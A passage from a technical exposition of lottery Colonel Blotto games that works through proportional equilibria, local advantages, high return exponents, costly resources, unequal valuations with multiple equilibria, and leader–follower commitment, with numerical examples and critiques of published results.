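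Anbarci and colleagues also show that the equilibrium is unique with two players and the lottery rule. They leave the case of three or more players open, but the guarantee argument proves uniqueness there too under the lottery rule. At any stage, each player can secure a share of the remaining value equal to its share of the remaining budgets. These shares add up to all the remaining value, so each player gets exactly its share in equilibrium. If one player follows the proportional rule from that stage on, the others' combined spending must therefore be proportional too, starting with the current battle. The others choose their amounts for that battle without seeing that player's amount, so they spend the same in the supposed equilibrium. Applying this to every player fixes all the amounts for the current battle, and the same argument applies to the next one. The argument fails only when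 a single player has money left, since any positive amounts then win everything.

In a preprint with the same title, Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2022) also let budgets change during the game, as when a donor gives money to a candidate after several primaries. They conclude that each player should still spend its current budget in proportion to the remaining values. This is right only if the change is a surprise. Suppose A has 60 units and knows that 60 more will arrive after the first battle, while B spends 20, 12 and 8. If A follows the proportional rule, it spends 30 on the first battle and 90 on the other two, and earns 7.09. If it instead spends 60 on the first battle and 60 on the other two, it earns 7.5. The published version leaves out these budget changes.

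Anbarci and colleagues also state the theorem too broadly, for every return exponent above zero. They explain in a footnote that they do not require an exponent below 2, partly because the budgets are fixed and worthless if unspent. But their proof for general exponents shows only that a player's marginal gain is the same on every battlefield when everyone spends proportionally. That is enough to prove an equilibrium for exponents up to 1, where the payoffs are concave. Above 1 the payoffs are no longer concave everywhere, and a player may do better with a very different allocation.

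The problem appears in a game with an exponent of 10 and battlefields worth 4, 3 and 3. The running example can't be used here because Anbarci and colleagues exclude games in which one battlefield is worth as much as all the others together. A has 60 units and B has 40. If both follow the proportional rule, B wins each battle with probability 0.017 and earns 0.17. If B instead skips the first battle and spends 20 on each of the other two, where A still spends 18, B wins each of those with probability 0.74 and earns 4.45. So the proportional rule is not an equilibrium in this game, although the theorem as published covers it.

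## Changing the odds: returns to spending, local advantages and costly resources

Under the lottery rule, two sides that spend the same amount on a battlefield have the same chance of winning it. Many real contests are less even. A party may have loyal voters in one region, or a firm may already fill the shelves in one town. Contests also differ in how much a lead in spending matters. A more general rule for the odds covers both. The players still agree on the values, and A's chance of winning battlefield i is now

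p_i = a_i x_i^r_i/(a_i x_i^r_i + y_i^r_i).

The number a_i is A's local advantage. When both sides spend the same on the battlefield, A wins it with probability a_i/(a_i + 1), which is 80 percent if a_i = 4 and 20 percent if a_i = 1/4. The return exponent r_i may also differ between battlefields.

### The equilibrium formula

With these odds, extra spending on battlefield i raises A's payoff at the rate v_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i)/x_i per unit and B's at the rate v_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i)/y_i. The numerators are the same because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two amounts, so each side gains the same amount by raising its own spending there by 1 percent.

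In an equilibrium, each player's rate must be equal across the battlefields. Dividing one rate by the other shows that x_i/y_i is also the same everywhere, so it must equal X/Y, exactly as in Friedman's game. The chances of winning then follow from the budgets alone:

p_i = a_i X^r_i/(a_i X^r_i + Y^r_i).

Once p_i is known, equal rates require each player's spending to be proportional to the weight

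w_i = v_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i).

A spends X w_i/W and B spends Y w_i/W, where W is the sum of the weights. Robson derived this formula for exponents up to 1.

The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is largest, at 0.25, when the two sides have even chances, and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes more certain. Both sides therefore spend more per point of value where the result is open and where the odds respond more strongly to outspending. If a_i and r_i are the same on every battlefield, p_i is too, and spending is again proportional to value. Otherwise it is proportional only by coincidence, for example when the budgets are equal and A has a fourfold advantage on some battlefields while B has the same advantage on all the others.

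For exponents up to 1, the payoffs are concave, so these allocations form an equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique, even if players may randomise, because in a constant-sum game a strategy from one equilibrium is a best reply to the opponent's strategy from any other, and here each equilibrium allocation has only one best reply.

### What a local advantage does

Suppose both players have 50 units, the values are 5, 3 and 2, and A has a fourfold advantage on the first battlefield. A's chance there is 0.8, so the weight is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.80. The chances on the other two are even, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.50. Both players put about 39, 37 and 24 percent of their budgets on the three battlefields, or 19.5, 18.3 and 12.2 units, and A earns 6.5. The advantage lowers both players' share for the first battlefield from 50 to 39 percent, because B has less to gain there and A needs less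 to hold it. The allocation would be the same if B had the fourfold advantage.

Uchiyama (内山) found this pattern in the 1966 note on advertising, almost forty years before Robson's paper. Friedman's firms differ only in their budgets, but Uchiyama's also differ in "selling power", the chance that a shopper comes across the product. Uchiyama measures it by multiplying the share of shops that stock the brand by the share of shelf space it fills. Suppose 80 percent of a town's shops stock one brand, which fills half the shelf, and 40 percent stock its rival, which fills a quarter. Their selling powers are 0.4 and 0.1, so the first brand has a fourfold advantage.

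In Uchiyama's model, two firms with budgets A and B compete in markets of size S_i, where their selling powers are p_i and q_i. Both firms spend in proportion to p_i q_i S_i/(A p_i + B q_i)², which is the weight w_i with an exponent of 1 and a local advantage of p_i/q_i. When p_i = q_i in every market, this reduces to Friedman's solution. Uchiyama noted that firms with equal budgets should spend more than in proportion to market size where they are evenly matched and less where one has a large advantage, and that experienced advertisers already did so.

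With unequal budgets, a local advantage can also increase spending. The table uses the earlier budgets of 60 and 40 and changes the odds only on the first battlefield. The allocations are rounded.

| First battlefield | A's chance there | A's allocation | B's allocation | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery rule | 0.60 | 30.0, 18.0, 12.0 | 20.0, 12.0, 8.0 | 6.00 |
| A has a fourfold advantage | 0.86 | 20.3, 23.8, 15.9 | 13.5, 15.9, 10.6 | 7.29 |
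| B has a fourfold advantage | 0.27 | 27.1, 19.7, 13.1 | 18.1, 13.1, 8.8 | 4.36 |
| Return exponent of 1/2 | 0.55 | 20.4, 23.8, 15.8 | 13.6, 15.8, 10.6 | 5.75 |

Robson shows that both players spend the most on a battlefield when a_i = (Y/X)^r_i, the advantage that offsets the gap between the budgets. Here that value is 2/3. Each of B's units then counts for as much as one and a half of A's, so the chances on the first battlefield are even, and A spends 30.6 units there, slightly more than under the lottery rule.

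When B has the fourfold advantage, A spends 50% more than B on every battlefield but gets a lower payoff, 4.36 against 5.64. Robson proves in general that the richer player can end up with the lower payoff.

The last row shows a noisier contest, with an exponent of 1/2. Spending has less influence on who wins, so both sides move about a third of their money out of the first battlefield. Robson finds that a higher exponent always helps the richer side. It is certain to raise spending on the battlefield only if the budgets are equal, and can lower spending there if they are very unequal. For example, if A has ten times B's budget and no local advantage, raising r_i from 1/2 to 1 cuts r_i p_i(1 − p_i) from 0.091 to 0.083, because A becomes very likely to win.

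When the exponent is 1, the square-root formula still gives the best reply under a local advantage if the player first converts the opponent's spending into its own units. Each unit A spends on battlefield i counts as a_i units for B, and each unit B spends there counts as 1/a_i units for A. In the example with 50 units each, suppose A ignores its fourfold advantage on the first battlefield and spends proportionally, (25, 15, 10). B should treat this as (100, 15, 10), and its best reply is (16.7, 20.0, 13.3). B then earns 3.57 instead of 3.50, so A loses at most 0.07 by ignoring its advantage.

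### Head starts

Some advantages are amounts already in place, like a garrison or a base of regular customers, and don't multiply later spending. Robson models them by adding a fixed amount to what a player spends. If both sides have the same head start h_i, A's chance becomes

(h_i + x_i)/(2h_i + x_i + y_i).

This removes the lottery rule's jump at zero, so both players can now leave a battlefield empty in equilibrium.

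Suppose each player has 50 units and a head start of 30 on the third battlefield, which is worth 2, and no head start elsewhere. If both spend nothing there, an extra unit adds 2/(4 × 30) ≈ 0.017 to a player's payoff. On the other two battlefields, worth 8 in total, each player spends (31.25, 18.75), and an extra unit adds 0.04. Neither has a reason to spend on the third battlefield, so they split its value evenly. They would spend there only if each had more than 120 units. Robson points out a feature of these equilibria: below that budget, a small change in the third battlefield's value changes both players' payoffs but not their spending.

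### Exponents above 1

When the exponent is above 1, the allocations from Robson's formula may not be an equilibrium, as the game with an exponent of 10 showed. Xu and Zhou (2018) prove in *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* that a pure equilibrium exists for any values and budgets when every exponent is at most 1. They also construct games with no pure equilibrium in which only one battlefield has an exponent above 1.

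In one such game, A has 90 units and B has 30, and the exponent is 2 on the battlefield worth 5 and 1 on the other two. Under the formula, B spends (14.7, 9.2, 6.1) and earns 1.75. B's chance of winning the first battlefield is only 0.1, because an exponent of 2 turns A's threefold lead in spending into ninefold odds. If B abandons that battlefield and divides the 30 units over the other two, where A has 27.6 and 18.4, B can earn 1.98.

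This failure rules out every pure equilibrium, because the formula gives the only allocations that use every battlefield and have equal rates, and the earlier argument against empty battlefields holds for any exponent. Finding one profitable change from the formula's allocation is therefore enough to show that any equilibrium must involve random allocations.

The failure comes from the shape of the payoff. With an exponent above 1, a player's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve, rising at an increasing rate and then at a decreasing rate as the player spends more. A choice that equalizes the rates can then be a poor one. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, note in a related model that a zero derivative may mark a local minimum, or a local maximum that is not the best choice overall. These two cases need separate tests.

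**The local test.** Differentiating A's rate once more gives

v_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i)[r_i(1 − 2p_i) − 1]/x_i².

A's payoff from the battlefield is concave at this point if the bracket is negative. For B the sign of 1 − 2p_i reverses, so the payoffs of both players are concave there if

r_i|1 − 2p_i| < 1.

If this holds on every battlefield, no small change in the allocation helps either player. If it fails for the same player on two battlefields, that player gains by shifting a little money between them, in either direction. If it fails for a player on only one battlefield, small changes may still not help that player, provided the payoffs on the other battlefields are concave enough to outweigh the failure.

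With budgets of 90 and 30 and an exponent of 2 on every battlefield, p_i = 9/10 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the test fails everywhere. The formula gives the proportional allocations (45, 27, 18) for A and (15, 9, 6) for B, and B earns 1. Moving 3 units from the second battlefield to the first raises B's payoff to 1.031, and moving 3 units the other way raises it to 1.027. B's proportional allocation is worse for B than any other allocation close to it.

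With equal budgets and no local advantages, p_i = 1/2 and the local test holds for any exponent, but a large change in spending may still raise a player's payoff. Suppose three battlefields are worth 1 each, both players have the same budget, and the exponent is 3. If both split their budgets evenly, each has an expected payoff of 1.5. A player who abandons one battlefield can spend one and a half times as much as the opponent on each of the other two. The odds there are 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, so the chance of winning each is 0.771 and the expected payoff is 1.543.

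The same calculation works for other games in which the exponent is r everywhere and no one has a local advantage. Suppose A spends proportionally, and B keeps only battlefields that hold a share s of the total value, dividing its budget among them in proportion to value. B earns

V s/(1 + k s^r), where k = (X/Y)^r.

The formula's allocation corresponds to s = 1. If any available s below 1 gives more, there is no pure equilibrium. Swapping X and Y gives the test for A.

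In the running example with an exponent of 2, proportional spending is not an equilibrium, even though it passes the local test because 2 × 0.385 = 0.77 is below 1. B earns 3.08 from its proportional allocation, but would earn 3.28 by dropping the battlefield worth 2, 3.33 by dropping the one worth 3, or 3.20 by dropping the one worth 5.

Players are more tempted to abandon a battlefield when there are more of them, because they give up less value by doing so. With equal budgets and equal values, abandoning one battlefield is never worthwhile if there are two. It becomes worthwhile above an exponent of 2.71 with three battlefields, 2.41 with four and 2.12 with ten.

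The formula gives an equilibrium whenever both players' chances of winning each battlefield i are at least (r_i − 1)/r_i. On a battlefield where B's payoff curve is S-shaped, a straight line from the origin just touches the curve where B's chance of winning is (r − 1)/r. If B's chance under the formula is at least that high, the tangent at B's allocation never falls below the curve. These tangents have the same slope on every battlefield because B's marginal returns are equal, so no reallocation of B's budget, of any size, can raise B's total payoff. The same argument applies to A.

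The local test requires only half of this, a chance above (r − 1)/(2r). When a player's chance lies between the two thresholds, the answer depends on how the total value is divided among the battlefields, so the abandonment test is needed. The table gives the exponents at which the two thresholds take effect in games with the same exponent on every battlefield and no local advantages.

| Ratio of budgets | Proportional equilibrium for any values up to r = | No pure equilibrium above r = |
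|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.00 | depends on the values |
| 3 to 2 | 1.54 | 2.30 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.49 |

The running example has budgets in the ratio 3 to 2. Its proportional equilibrium is safe up to an exponent of 1.54 and breaks down from about 1.62, when B starts to gain by dropping the battlefield worth 2. So an exponent slightly above 1 does little harm unless one side is much richer or has a large local advantage. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) discusses how the odds approach the highest-allocation rule as the exponent grows.

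### When resources have a price

So far, unspent budget has been worth nothing. Now suppose that each unit costs A an amount c_A, either because A has to buy it or because A could use it elsewhere, and costs B an amount c_B. If neither budget runs out, a player stops spending on a battlefield when the last unit earns just what it costs. Under the lottery rule this means

v_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)² = c_A and v_i x_i/(x_i + y_i)² = c_B.

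Dividing gives c_A x_i = c_B y_i, so both sides pay the same total cost on each battlefield. Substituting back gives

x_i = v_i c_B/(c_A + c_B)² and y_i = v_i c_A/(c_A + c_B)².

Spending is again proportional to value. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the same expressions for a contest over a single prize.

In the running example, suppose a unit costs A 0.05 and B 0.10. A spends (22.2, 13.3, 8.9), or 44.4 of its 60 units, and B spends (11.1, 6.7, 4.4), or 22.2 of its 40. Each pays 2.22 in total. A wins two thirds of the value on average and keeps 4.44 after costs, and B keeps 1.11. A player's payoff net of costs is V times the square of its chance of winning. Díaz-García and colleagues give a larger figure, V times the chance itself, which leaves out the cost of the spending.

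Without a binding budget, the game reduces to a set of separate single-battlefield problems, as Liu and colleagues note, citing work by Iliaev and others. If the third battlefield's value rose from 2 to 4, A would spend another 8.9 units there without changing its spending on the other two. With a fixed budget, A would have to take any extra money from those two.

The same expressions also cover fixed budgets if c_A and c_B stand for what each player's last unit earns. In Friedman's equilibrium for the running example, the last unit earns A 0.04 and B 0.06. Substituting these rates for the costs gives x_i = 6v_i, or (30, 18, 12). If a leftover unit is worth less than 0.04 to A and less than 0.06 to B, both players spend their whole budgets and the cost does not change the equilibrium.

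Sometimes only one player's budget binds. With c_A = 0.02 and c_B = 0.10, A would like to spend 69 units but has only 60, so it spends them all, still as (30, 18, 12). B responds with (8.7, 5.2, 3.5) and keeps more than half its budget. Both allocations remain proportional to value.

With local advantages and other exponents, each side spends v_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i) in money on battlefield i, which is the weight from the start of this section. The ratio c_B/c_A replaces X/Y in the formula for p_i, and the amounts need no scaling to fit a budget. The pattern of spending is therefore the same as in the budget game when X/Y = c_B/c_A.

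Costs do change what happens at high exponents, because a player can now save money by giving up. If all exponents are the same, spending on a battlefield yields a profit only if the player's chance of winning is at least (r − 1)/r, as in the tangent argument above. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) derives the same minimum for a single contest with costly spending and concludes that no pure equilibrium exists if every contestant's exponent exceeds 2. Two players would each need more than a half chance of winning, which is impossible, and a player spending alone would want to cut its spending to almost nothing. With fixed budgets, pure equilibria can survive at exponents above 2, since money taken off one battlefield can only go to another. Over three equal battlefields with equal budgets, the even split is still an equilibrium at an exponent of 2.5, and dropping a battlefield would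 lower a player's payoff from 1.5 to 1.47.

The safe range of exponents is narrower when the battlefields do not carry separate prizes. In the model of Fan and colleagues, two players with different unit costs fight n battles, and the prize depends only on how many each wins. They prove that an exponent of at most 2/(n + 1) ensures a unique equilibrium, in which each player spends equally on every battle, for any such prize rule and any costs. With three battles the limit is 1/2, below the lottery rule's exponent of 1. Above the limit, a contest decided by majority has no pure equilibrium if the players' costs differ enough.

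A price per unit can also keep players out. With three players and common values, Díaz-García and colleagues' conditions imply that the player with the highest unit cost stays out if that cost is at least the sum of the other two. If A and B pay 0.05 and 0.10 per unit, a third player C who pays 0.15 or more spends nothing on any battlefield. If C pays 0.12, C takes part, and A, B and C spend 4.66, 1.92 and 0.82 units per point of value. With fixed budgets, every player takes part, because a player's money has no other use.

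*Networks in Conflict* (Xu, Zenou and Zhou, 2019) allows almost any cost function, so unit costs can vary, and treats a fixed budget as a cost that becomes infinite at the limit. Under mild conditions on the costs and the odds, pure equilibria always exist, and any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If costs rise steeply enough with spending, the equilibrium is unique. Rising unit costs link the battlefields again, because spending on one makes the next unit more expensive on all of them, and a player may then abandon some battlefields in equilibrium. *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests* (2025) gives a four-step closed-form procedure for players who have a budget and also pay a linear cost for taking part.

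### When winning costs money

In some contests the winner must spend part of its fighting budget to keep what it has won. Nowik and Nowik, in *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings*, analyse battles fought in sequence under the lottery rule, in which the winner of battle k immediately loses a fixed amount c_k from its budget. The idea came from research on nerve cells that compete for muscle fibres and must then maintain the fibres they win.

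Their equilibrium adjusts the proportional rule for battles fought in sequence. Each player spends its proportional share for the current battle minus its expected fee, which is c_k times its chance of winning. Suppose the battles in the running example take place in the order 5, 3, 2, and the fee for winning the first is 10 units. A's proportional share is 30 and its chance of winning is 0.6, so it spends 30 − 6 = 24. B spends 20 − 4 = 16.

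If A wins, it has 26 units left against B's 24. If it loses, it has 36 against 14. The 5 remaining points are worth 2.6 or 3.6 to A, so its expected total is 0.6 × (5 + 2.6) + 0.4 × 3.6 = 6, the same as without the fee. Nowik and Nowik prove that, if both budgets are large enough to cover the fees, each player can guarantee its share of the total value, X/(X + Y) for A, and the equilibrium is unique. In this example each player needs more than 20 units. Otherwise a player may run out of money before the last battle, and the proof no longer applies.

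## When the two sides value the battlefields differently

A region that is vital to one party may matter little to the other, and two firms may earn different margins in the same town. The proportional solution still holds if the value ratio, A's value for a battlefield divided by B's, is the same everywhere. If the ratio varies, the two sides no longer spend the same shares of their budgets on each battlefield, and finding the equilibrium requires solving an equation, usually numerically.

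From here on, a_i > 0 is A's value for battlefield i, b_i > 0 is B's value, and t_i = a_i/b_i is the value ratio. V_A and V_B are the two sides' total values. In the previous section, a_i was a local advantage.

### Proportional valuations

Suppose A values the three battlefields at 5, 3 and 2 and B values them at 10, 6 and 4, so that every value ratio is 1/2. B's payoff is then always twice what it would be if B used A's values. Doubling all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which allocation earns the most, so the best replies and the equilibrium are the same as if both sides used A's values. A spends (30, 18, 12) and earns 6, and B spends (20, 12, 8) and earns 8.

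The payoffs in this game do not add up to a constant, since the total is 10 if A wins everything and 20 if B does. The game still has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game. The argument also works for other winning rules, more players and mixed strategies. A party that considers the whole election twice as important as its rival does should therefore divide its money as it would if the stakes were equal.

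If unspent units are worth something, doubling B's values has the same effect as halving B's cost per unit, so B may spend more in total. Under the lottery rule, spending on each battlefield is still proportional to its value.

### One equation for all other cases

With unequal value ratios, the marginal conditions under the lottery rule are

a_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)² = λ_A and b_i x_i/(x_i + y_i)² = λ_B.

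Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

x_i/y_i = m t_i, where m = λ_B/λ_A.

A outspends B most heavily where A's value is highest relative to B's. The number m is the same on every battlefield and measures how much another unit is worth to B, in B's points, compared with what it is worth to A in A's points. Putting x_i = m t_i y_i back into A's condition gives both allocations up to a common factor:

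y_i is proportional to a_i/(1 + m t_i)², and x_i to m a_i t_i/(1 + m t_i)².

Only m is still unknown, and the budgets determine it, because the amounts have to add up to X and Y:

X/Y = m · [Σ a_i t_i/(1 + m t_i)²] / [Σ a_i/(1 + m t_i)²].

Every positive solution m gives an equilibrium, because the payoffs are concave and equal marginal returns across battlefields are therefore enough to make each side's spending optimal. At least one solution always exists, since the right-hand side goes from 0 to infinity as m does. All solutions lie between X/(Y t_max) and X/(Y t_min), where t_max and t_min are the largest and smallest value ratios, so a numerical search can be limited to this range.

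If B's values in the running example change to 2, 3 and 5, the value ratios are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. With budgets of 60 and 40, m must lie between 0.6 and 3.75, and the solution is m = 1.70.

| A's value | B's value | Value ratio | A spends | B spends | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 23.7 | 5.6 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 21.5 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 0.40 |

A earns 6.75 and B earns 4.47, compared with 6 and 4 when both use A's values. Both gain because each wins more often on the battlefields it values more.

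If each side spends in proportion to its own values, A spends (30, 18, 12) and B spends (8, 12, 20). These allocations are not an equilibrium, because A's next unit would earn 0.028 on the first battlefield and 0.040 on the second. They are still a fair approximation here, because A could gain only 0.025 by switching to its best reply, and B only 0.04.

The proportional rule still holds among battlefields with the same value ratio. The factor (1 + m t_i)² is the same for all of them, so each side divides its money between them in proportion to value. An analyst can merge them into one battlefield, solve the smaller game and then split each side's spending on it by the same rule.

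The one-unknown method also covers the local advantages and return exponents of the previous section, as long as no exponent exceeds 1. The ratio x_i/y_i is still m t_i, and the equation for m becomes

X/Y = m · [Σ a_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i)] / [Σ b_i r_i p_i(1 − p_i)],

where p_i is A's chance of winning battlefield i when it outspends B there by the factor m t_i.

### When a closed form exists

Let k be the number of distinct value ratios. Moving everything to one side turns the equation for the lottery rule into

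Σ a_i (m t_i − X/Y)/(1 + m t_i)² = 0.

Merging battlefields with equal ratios gives a sum of k terms. Multiplying this sum by all the squared denominators gives a polynomial in m of degree 2k − 1.

With k = 1 the polynomial is linear, so m = X/(Y t) and both sides spend in proportion to value. This is Friedman's solution. With k = 2 it is a cubic,

a_1 (m t_1 − X/Y)(1 + m t_2)² + a_2 (m t_2 − X/Y)(1 + m t_1)² = 0,

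which the standard formula for cubic equations solves, though a numerical solution is usually more convenient.

Liu and colleagues publish an example that can test the cubic. A values two battlefields at 1 and 5, B values them at 1 and 0.5, and the budgets are 2 and 1. The value ratios are 1 and 10, and the cubic simplifies to

50m³ − 30m² − 3m − 4 = 0.

Its only real solution is m = 0.8, so A spends 0.8 times as much as B on the first battlefield and 8 times as much on the second. A allocates (0.667, 1.333) and B allocates (0.833, 0.167), with payoffs of 4.889 for A and 0.611 for B. This is the equilibrium that Liu and colleagues report.

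With k = 3 the polynomial has degree 5, and no general formula in radicals (one that uses only arithmetic and roots) exists. The modified running example proves this. Its equation is

2000m⁵ + 4190m⁴ − 1494m³ − 12259m² − 10360m − 3000 = 0.

The Galois group of this polynomial, which describes the algebraic symmetries among its five solutions, contains every permutation of them, so by Galois theory the solutions have no formula in radicals. A reader can confirm this with a computer algebra system by factoring the polynomial modulo small primes. It has no linear factor modulo 19 and splits into factors of degrees 1 and 4 modulo 13, so it doesn't factor over the rational numbers. Modulo 11 it splits into factors of degrees 1, 1 and 3, and an irreducible quintic with these factorizations modulo 13 and 11 has the full group. A general formula in radicals for more than three ratios would have to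 cover this case, so none exists.

Some games can still have simple solutions. If the budgets in the modified example were 50 each, B's side of the game would be the same as A's with the battlefields in reverse order, and m would be 1. A would spend (23.4, 17.2, 9.4), and B would spend the same amounts in reverse order. But a published formula that claims to cover every set of valuations without leaving an equation to solve must be wrong.

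The equilibrium also requires more information than Friedman's, because each side's shares now depend on the ratio of the budgets. In Liu and colleagues' example, A puts a third of its budget on the first battlefield when the budgets are 2 and 1, but only 5 percent when they are 0.5 and 1.

### Several equilibria in one game

A cubic can have three positive solutions, and each one is then a separate equilibrium. Suppose A values two battlefields at 10 and 1, B values them at 1 and 10, and both have 100 units. The equation is

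10m³ − 71m² + 71m − 10 = 0,

or (m − 1)(10m² − 61m + 10) = 0, with solutions of about 0.169, 1 and 5.93.

| m | A spends | B spends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.169 | 99.3, 0.7 | 58.9, 41.1 | 6.29 | 10.21 |
| 1 | 90.9, 9.1 | 9.1, 90.9 | 9.18 | 9.18 |
| 5.93 | 41.1, 58.9 | 0.7, 99.3 | 10.21 | 6.29 |

In the middle equilibrium, each side concentrates on the battlefield it values most. In the last one, A spends most of its money on B's favourite. B has to spend nearly everything there to defend it, which leaves A's own favourite almost uncontested and frees A's money for the attack. The first equilibrium is the same with the roles reversed. The players therefore disagree about which equilibrium is best, and the rules of the game don't select one. If they play strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium.

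Because this game is not constant-sum, its equilibria can have different payoffs. By spending in proportion to its own values, each side can still guarantee itself a share of its own total value equal to its share of the combined budget. Here that guarantee is 5.5 for each player, well below the lowest equilibrium payoff of 6.29.

Repeated best replies, which worked well in the earlier simulations, fail in this game. If A starts at (92, 8), close to the middle equilibrium, B replies with (11.5, 88.5). A then plays (95.0, 5.0) and B plays (21.0, 79.0). A's best reply is then to spend nothing on the second battlefield, which leaves B with no best reply. A safer method is to look for all solutions of the equation between its two bounds.

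### When there is only one

The game can have more than one equilibrium only if the players disagree strongly about the relative worth of two battlefields. The measure of this disagreement is κ, the largest value ratio divided by the smallest. In the example, A thinks the first battlefield is worth ten times the second and B thinks the opposite, so κ = 100. If κ is below 17 + 12√2, or about 34, the equilibrium is unique whatever the budgets.

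When m rises by 1 percent, the right-hand side of the equation for m changes by 1 − 2D percent, where D is the difference between two averages of A's chances of winning. The first average weights each battlefield by A's spending there, and the second by B's. If D is always below 1/2, the right-hand side always rises with m, so it can equal X/Y for only one value of m.

D is large only if A's chances vary widely between battlefields and the two sides divide their budgets differently. For a given κ, A's chances on two battlefields can differ by at most (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), and the players' budget shares can differ by at most the same fraction. So D cannot exceed the square of this fraction, which reaches 1/2 at κ = 17 + 12√2.

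The threshold cannot be raised. With equal budgets and values of (6, 1) and (1, 6), κ is 36, and the equation has the solutions 2/3, 1 and 3/2. A earns 4.9, 5.29 or 5.6, depending on the equilibrium. But a κ above 34 does not guarantee several equilibria, because the budgets and the sizes of the values also matter. The modified running example has a κ of 6.25 and Liu and colleagues' example has a κ of 10, so both have a single equilibrium whatever the budgets.

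### What the published results establish

Osório's *The lottery Blotto game* (2013) gives a method for computing every pure-strategy equilibrium for any valuations, and Duffy and Matros cite it as the extension of Friedman's result to players with different values. With three or more value ratios, the method involves an equation that has to be solved numerically. Friedman's equilibrium is unique, but a game between players with different values can have several equilibria, as the game with three equilibria shows.

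Kim, Kim and Kim (2018) characterise all the equilibria for two players in *A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations*. Liu and colleagues report that the paper includes an example with more than one equilibrium. In *Pure strategy Nash Equilibrium in 2-contestant generalized lottery Colonel Blotto games*, Li and Zheng (2022) give sufficient conditions for uniqueness for a wider class of games where the return exponents and the players' effectiveness can also vary. For the lottery rule, they reduce the equilibrium to a single equation with the same bounds on the unknown. As Liu and colleagues restate it, this is the equation above multiplied by m, which adds no positive solutions.

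Under the lottery rule, the equilibrium is unique for all budgets when the two sides' valuations are proportional or differ only moderately, but it may not be unique when they differ greatly. Duffy and Matros write that the lottery rule makes any equilibrium unique, but their model gives all players the same values. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (2015) reports that differing valuations can also produce several equilibria with different payoffs under the highest-allocation rule.

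Kim and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players, provided each player values every battlefield. The condition is needed because Feldman and colleagues' example, with a machine that only one user wanted, had no equilibrium.

With three or more players, one unknown is no longer enough, because each player faces a different set of opponents. If n players with marginal rates λ_1 to λ_n all spend something on a battlefield that they value at v_1 to v_n, their combined spending there is

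(n − 1)/(λ_1/v_1 + … + λ_n/v_n).

The n budgets then determine the n rates. With more than two players, a player may spend nothing on a battlefield in equilibrium, which never happens with two players. Suppose A, B and C have 100 units each and compete over two battlefields. A and B value both battlefields at 1, while C values the first at less than 0.29 and the second at 1. A and B each spend about 59 units on the first battlefield and 41 on the second. C spends all 100 on the second, because a unit moved to the first would earn C less than it does on the second.

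### Moving first

Sometimes one side has to show its allocation before the other chooses. For example, a large retailer may publish its budget plan, and smaller rivals then respond. This is a Stackelberg game, and the player who commits first is the leader. Liu and colleagues work out the leader's best commitment under the lottery rule and compare it with the equilibrium when both sides choose simultaneously.

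Let A be the leader and suppose that B's best reply uses every battlefield. B replies with the square-root formula, so A's payoff becomes

(Σ a_i √(x_i/b_i)) · (Σ √(b_i x_i))/(X + Y).

Both sums are weighted sums of the square roots √x_i. The squares of these roots add up to X, so they form a vector of fixed length, and the product is largest when this vector points midway between the two vectors of weights. This gives

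x_i proportional to b_i (t_i + c)², where c² = (Σ a_i²/b_i)/V_B,

which is the formula that Liu and colleagues derive by another route. A's payoff is then

X/(X + Y) · ½[V_A + √(V_B · Σ a_i²/b_i)].

The leader's problem has a closed-form solution for any number of value ratios, but the simultaneous game has no general closed-form solution when there are three or more.

If valuations are proportional, the square root equals V_A and A's best commitment is the proportional allocation. A then earns X V_A/(X + Y), the same as in the simultaneous game, because proportional valuations make the game equivalent to a constant-sum game.

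If the two sides' values are not proportional, the square root is larger than V_A and A earns more than its budget share. In the running example with B's values changed to 2, 3 and 5, A commits (29.4, 16.0, 14.5) and B replies with (3.7, 14.0, 22.3). A earns 6.83 instead of 6.75, and B earns 4.65 instead of 4.47. B also gains because A, by committing, moves about 5.5 units from the second battlefield to the first, which B values least.

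When valuations are not proportional, the commitment can still coincide with the simultaneous equilibrium, but only if there are exactly two distinct value ratios. In the simultaneous equilibrium, x_i is proportional to b_i t_i²/(1 + m t_i)². This matches the commitment formula only if c/t_i + m t_i is the same on every battlefield, and c/t + m t takes any given value for at most two values of t. With two ratios t_1 and t_2, m must equal c/(t_1 t_2), and the equation for m then determines the ratio of the budgets.

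In Liu and colleagues' example, the leader's formula and the simultaneous equilibrium agree when A's budget is about 1.69 times B's. The leader's formula always puts 27 percent of A's budget on the first battlefield, while the simultaneous equilibrium puts 5 percent there when A's budget is half of B's and 33 percent when it is twice B's.

| A's budget (B has 1) | A's payoff, simultaneous | A's payoff, leading | B's payoff, simultaneous | B's payoff, following |
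|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.161 | 2.458 | 1.223 | 1.079 |
| 2 | 4.889 | 4.915 | 0.611 | 0.657 |

Below the critical ratio, A's commitment moves money towards the battlefield B prefers, and B loses. Above it, the commitment moves money away from that battlefield, and both players gain.

The formula stops working when A is rich enough to drive B off a battlefield, which happens in this example once A has about 2.8 times B's budget. In principle, A would then have to compare all 2ⁿ − 1 sets of battlefields that B might contest, where n is the number of battlefields. Liu and colleagues prove that only n of these sets matter. In each one, B contests the battlefields with the lowest ratios of A's value to B's and abandons the rest. A solves a one-variable problem for each set and picks the best result.

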